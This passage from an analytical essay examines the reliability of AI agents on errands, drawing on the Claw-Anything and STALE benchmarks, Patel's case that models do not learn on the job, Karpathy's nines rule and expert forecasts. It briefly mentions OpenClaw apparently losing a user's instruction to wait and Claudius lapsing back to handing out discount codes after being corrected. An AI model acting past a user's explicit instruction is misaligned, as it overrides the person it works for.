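| GLM-5.1 | 31.7% | 47.0% | 17.0% | 30.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.5% | 53.5% | 20.0% | 33.5 points |

The paper describes the gain as 23.7%, but it is 23.7 percentage points, so the success rate more than tripled. A small model ended up performing almost as well as GPT-5.5, the best model tested. Newer models would presumably score higher.

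The consistency gap more than doubled, as can happen when a model that used to fail nearly every time improves. If a model succeeds on each run with probability p, its chance of mixed results in three runs is 3p(1 − p). That chance is largest at p = 50%, so a model that starts near zero will look less consistent until it succeeds about half the time. The trained model also passed more than seven times as many tasks on all three runs as before. Still, GLM-5.1 had a slightly lower pass@1 than the trained model and a higher pass^3, so the training did more to widen the range of tasks the small model could do than to make it consistent. The training that Milletarì and Kundu studied improved consistency more than range.

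#### Whether the practice carries over

The training environments and the test used different invented people, so the model can't have memorised the calendars in the test. But the same simulator built both, and the main results cover only Claw-Anything's own tasks. The model may have learned how this simulator tends to hide a conflict, which might not help it on other tasks.

Results within the benchmark suggest that training helps more on some tasks than on others. The small model gained 28.4 points on tasks it could do by typing commands, but only 9.4 on tasks that also involved the phone. The training environments included phones too, so this isn't a clean test of unfamiliar work.

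A better test would give the trained model errands from another source, such as ShellBench. If its score there rose by 12 points, about half of the improvement would have carried over. If the score didn't change, a developer would have to build new practice material for each kind of errand. GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's LifeVal can't show whether improvement carries over either, because OpenAI used that benchmark to improve its models.

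Some errands would remain hard to simulate. *Claw-Anything* also includes tasks in which nobody asks for anything and the agent has to notice that the user needs help. In one comparison, agents succeeded on 25.9% of tasks with an explicit request and 6.7% of tasks without one. A simulator can include a need for the agent to notice, but whether a real person would welcome the interruption depends largely on that person's taste.

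### Learning on the job

Patel's main argument is that models don't improve with practice as a new employee does. He guessed he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten on these jobs and found no way to give them the kind of feedback that improves his human editors. When he rewrites a model's bad paragraph, its next suggestion is often good, but the model loses this sense of his style when the session ends.

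Written instructions can replace some of this learning. Patel compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He also found that Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the automatic summary of their session had left out the reason for the change.

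This is mainly an argument about the transfer gap. A benchmark gives every system the same instructions, whereas an office depends on habits that nobody has written down. Lost corrections also mean that an assistant keeps making the same mistake. Suppose it schedules 200 meetings a year and has a 10% chance each time of ignoring the same unwritten preference. Without learning, it will annoy the user about 20 times a year. If each correction has a chance s of sticking for good, the expected number of mistakes is at most

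1/s

however many meetings it schedules. Even if only half of the corrections stick, the user should expect no more than two mistakes in total. Claudius's return to discount codes in Anthropic's shop is an example of a correction that didn't stick.

#### Replies to Patel

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay but disputed that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models could do the same, but they are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples. He regards both as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also doubted that an inability to learn on the job was the main obstacle for most useful tasks, because models often failed at software work simply because they were confused or poor at acting as agents.

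A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied to Patel that they disagreed mostly about dates. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 a model would learn any office job as easily as a person does. The co-author put the date at the end of 2028, because AI systems will by then speed up AI research. Before that, companies could retrain a model every week, and later every day, on data from its work.

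In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. He also points out that companies pay suppliers to build environments where models practice using web browsers and Excel. He argues that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job.

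That inference is weaker than it looks, because teaching a common tool once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately, even if every copy could. Patel accepts this for browsers but not for the many skills that are specific to a single workplace. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel answers that nobody will build a training programme for each small task in each laboratory. Practice in enough different environments may also teach a model how to learn. Researchers could test this by measuring whether models with more varied training need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar task.

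By December, Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he thought that matching people might take another five to ten years. That is close to his earlier date of 2032.

#### Memories that go out of date

An assistant with a lasting memory can store corrections and preferences between sessions, but it also has to notice when they no longer apply. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented situations. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, so the assistant has to infer this. The conversations also contain a lot of unrelated chat.

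Each situation comes with three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact is still true. Another wrongly assumes that it is, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third asks for ordinary help, such as a plan for this week's commute, and mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg.

| Share of answers that took account of the change | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM |
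|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 80.5% | 22.0% | 19.8% | 90.0% |
| Question with a false assumption | 22.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary request | 63.0% | 23.0% | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 15.7% | 8.7% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best ordinary model in the study. When asked, it often recognised that a fact was out of date, but then gave advice that depended on the old fact. It did worse when the change was indirect, as with the broken leg, than when the new remark concerned the same fact, such as a new lease in another city.

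The questions with a false assumption are probably too strict. If a user breaks a leg and later says that they ride every day, the leg may have healed. A bicycle also needs maintenance while its owner recovers. Without those questions, Gemini's average rises from 55% to 72% and GPT-5.4's from 16% to 23%, but both models still make many mistakes.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype memory system called CUPMEM. When new information arrives, a model looks for older memories it might affect, including ones on related subjects, and decides whether to keep each one, replace it, or mark it as out of date or uncertain. The assistant then bases its answers only on memories that are still active. LightMem, an existing system, usually stored the new information but seldom revised the old. During storage it found the outdated memory in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those memories as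 needing an update.

With CUPMEM, the old and small GPT-4o-mini scored higher overall than Gemini, so the harness can remove some failures that look like limits of the model. But the lead comes from the questions that contain a false assumption. On ordinary requests, which are closest to an assistant's daily work, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM scored 37.5% and Gemini scored 63.0%. A better memory combined with a stronger model might beat both, but Chao and colleagues ran CUPMEM only with GPT-4o-mini in their main comparison.

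Remembering that a user has broken a leg is also much simpler than learning to edit the way the user likes. A system could get full marks on STALE and still be no better at editing Patel's transcripts after six months. The results support his view of the state of memory in spring 2026, but they neither confirm nor refute his predicted date for when models will learn on the job.

### What each further nine costs

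Engineers often count reliability in nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that each nine takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He thought his team had gained two or three nines in those five years and had more to go.

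If c is the work needed for one nine and the error rate starts at e₀, then after an amount of work w the error rate is

e₀ × 10^(−w/c)

Under this rule, steady work keeps dividing the error rate by ten, even though the second nine removes only nine errors in every 100 attempts and the third removes fewer than one. At Tesla's pace of 20 to 30 months per nine, getting from 90% to 99.9% would take three to five years.

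Under this rule, each nine takes a certain amount of work, so nines would come faster if companies did more work each year. If a nine takes two years at today's pace, three more years at that pace would add one and a half nines. If the amount of work doubled each year after the first, the same three years would add (1 + 2 + 4)/2 = 3.5 nines.

In the interview, Patel objected that much of the effort on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now have from the start, and that copying a model is far cheaper than building another car. Karpathy agreed that software should spread much faster than anything physical, but he wasn't sure how much of that perception and common sense language models already have, because they still have many gaps. When Patel suggested that cars need unusual reliability because crashes do so much harm, Karpathy replied that mistakes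 in important software can also be catastrophic.

Many routine decisions don't require as much reliability as driving. If delegating an errand saves s minutes and a mistake takes c minutes to fix, delegation saves time on average as long as the error rate is below s/c. If an errand saves five minutes and a mistake takes an hour to fix, the break-even error rate is about 8%. The error rate must be much lower for booking a non-refundable flight, or for an assistant that makes many decisions without supervision. At ten decisions a day, 99% reliability means a mistake about every ten days, and 99.9% means one about every 100 days.

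Karpathy's rule also doesn't distinguish between the two gaps. If an assistant's failures are occasional slips spread over all its tasks, adding the next nine narrows the consistency gap. If they come from tasks it always gets wrong, the developer has to find those tasks and fix the failures, and the consistency gap may hardly change. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra hadn't reached even the first nine under strict scoring, and it had both kinds of failure in similar amounts.

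#### Reliability and adoption

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the Princeton researchers behind the twelve reliability measures, write with Rabanser in *New Paper* that reliability lags behind capability and will keep limiting the use of agents unless developers work on it separately. They think this may be one reason agents have changed the economy only gradually while their test scores have risen sharply. Their later, corrected results still supported the main finding that overall reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

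They also describe two ways they could be wrong. Accuracy might become so high that nobody minds unpredictable errors in 1% of cases, though they believe that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%). Reliability might also keep improving in a straight line, in which case extrapolating from their results would make it perfect in about three years. They reject that projection because, like Karpathy, they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

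Neither Karpathy nor the Princeton group measured this rule for language models. Karpathy took it from cars, and the Princeton group states it as an expectation. The evidence that reliability improves slowly is also weaker for the consistency gap than for the Princeton group's overall score. GPT-6.1 Sol gave much steadier results than GPT-6 Luna in Bi and colleagues' tests, so a large improvement is possible among models released in the same year.

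If unreliability holds back adoption, agents should spread fastest where people can easily catch mistakes. Programming fits this prediction, since many mistakes in code are easy to find and undo. But programming also has the most training data and some of the most eager customers, so its early success isn't strong evidence for any one explanation. Rabanser and colleagues themselves write that organisations and social habits also slow adoption. Patel puts nearly all the blame on missing abilities. He thinks companies hire and train new people all the time and would take on AI workers just as readily if the models were good enough.

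### How quickly basic failures disappear

Failures that people called basic have often disappeared within a year or so. Leading models still made mistakes on school word problems in early 2025, but by November 2026 the best models made few mistakes even on Humanity's First Exam.

ARC-AGI-3 is the most dramatic recent case. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests to be easy for people and hard for AI, released it in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. People can solve all of them. The best of the leading models scored 0.50% at release. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, and in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

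Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which let it use OpenAI's features for managing its context during a long game. OpenAI described the test as saturated. The foundation uses the 62.7% to compare models and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

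The Standard figures are the better measure of how much the models themselves improved between March and September, but someone who uses Astra with OpenAI's own software might get closer to the higher score. The 37-point difference also suggests that much of what looked like poor reasoning came from the models losing track of earlier moves. They can have a similar problem with errands, as when OpenClaw apparently lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

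The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is small when measured in nines. If the score is treated as a success rate, the failure rate fell from 99.5% to 37.3%, which is less than half a nine. Changing the harness then added about two and a half nines. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a good example of how fast models can go from failing to mostly succeeding, but it doesn't test Karpathy's rule about the last errors. It also doesn't settle whether the transfer gap will last, because the same Astra failed more than a third of its runs on ShellBench, even though one of the harnesses there, Codex, also comes from OpenAI.

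#### Harder tests replace solved ones

The gap can also seem permanent because testers keep replacing the tests. Nobody learns much from a benchmark on which every model scores 99%, so researchers write a harder one. Suppose each new benchmark starts with a top score of 5%, the score rises steadily to 95%, and a new benchmark then takes its place. Over time, the average top score on the current benchmark is

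(5% + 95%)/2 = 50%

A reader who looks only at the newest benchmark will always find models failing about half of it, even if models improve so fast that each benchmark lasts six months instead of five years.

Claw-Anything's designers can adjust its difficulty. Success rates fall when they add more clutter, simulate more rounds of someone's life or plant more conflicts between records, and they could have increased all three if GPT-5.5 had scored 80%. Its actual score of 34.5% is far below the scores on earlier benchmarks, as the designers stress, partly because of how hard they chose to make the tasks. Without a human score under the same rules, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 65.5% an ordinary human assistant would have managed.

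However, a new test may be fairer than the old one because it covers something the old one missed. Patel writes that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have felt certain that it could automate half of all office work. It couldn't, and he concludes that his old idea of what such work requires was too narrow. There is a good case that ARC-AGI-3 covers something earlier tests missed, since people could solve every game from the start.

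Researchers could separate real progress from changes in the tests by keeping a fixed set of errands, measuring how often people complete them, and running each new generation of models in the same harness. They would need to keep the errands private so that companies couldn't train on them. Changes in the consistency gap on this set would show whether models were becoming steadier, and researchers could test a fresh sample of real requests each year to see whether any improvement reached ordinary use.

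### What forecasters expect

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which includes predictions of when AI will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. The median prediction was 2030 among experts, 2037 among the public, and 2028 among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

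Recent measurements suggest an earlier date. Claude Mythos Preview had a reported 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in spring 2026, which is 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. METR originally estimated that time horizons double about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in about ten months, around the start of 2027. The starting figure is uncertain, and forecasters may expect progress to slow down. Still, progress would have to be much slower than in recent years to match the experts' date.

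An 80% success rate would leave one task in five undone. The forecast doesn't distinguish occasional slips from tasks that an agent always fails, so it doesn't predict the size of the consistency gap.

The forecast also leaves out much of what makes errands difficult. METR measures its horizons on tidy tasks, which don't involve half-remembered preferences, a colleague who has changed the plan in another chat, or a decision about whether to ask before spending money. Most errands take a person only minutes, but an agent that can handle eight-hour programming tasks could still get them wrong, for example by booking dinner on the wrong evening.

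The institute's forecasters seem to expect a long wait before broader competence. Experts gave a median date of 2050, and superforecasters 2047, for an AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives before 2100. Those dates are about 20 years later than the forecasts for eight-hour tasks. Outperforming professionals in all those occupations is a much higher standard than running someone's diary, so useful assistants should come well before then.

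Patel's forecast from June 2025 is closer to everyday work. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including finding receipts on different websites and chasing people for missing invoices. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect agents that could do this reliably by the end of 2026. The end of 2026 is now about a month away, and failure rates on much shorter errands make that date look too early, although the published tests don't include a complete tax return of this kind.
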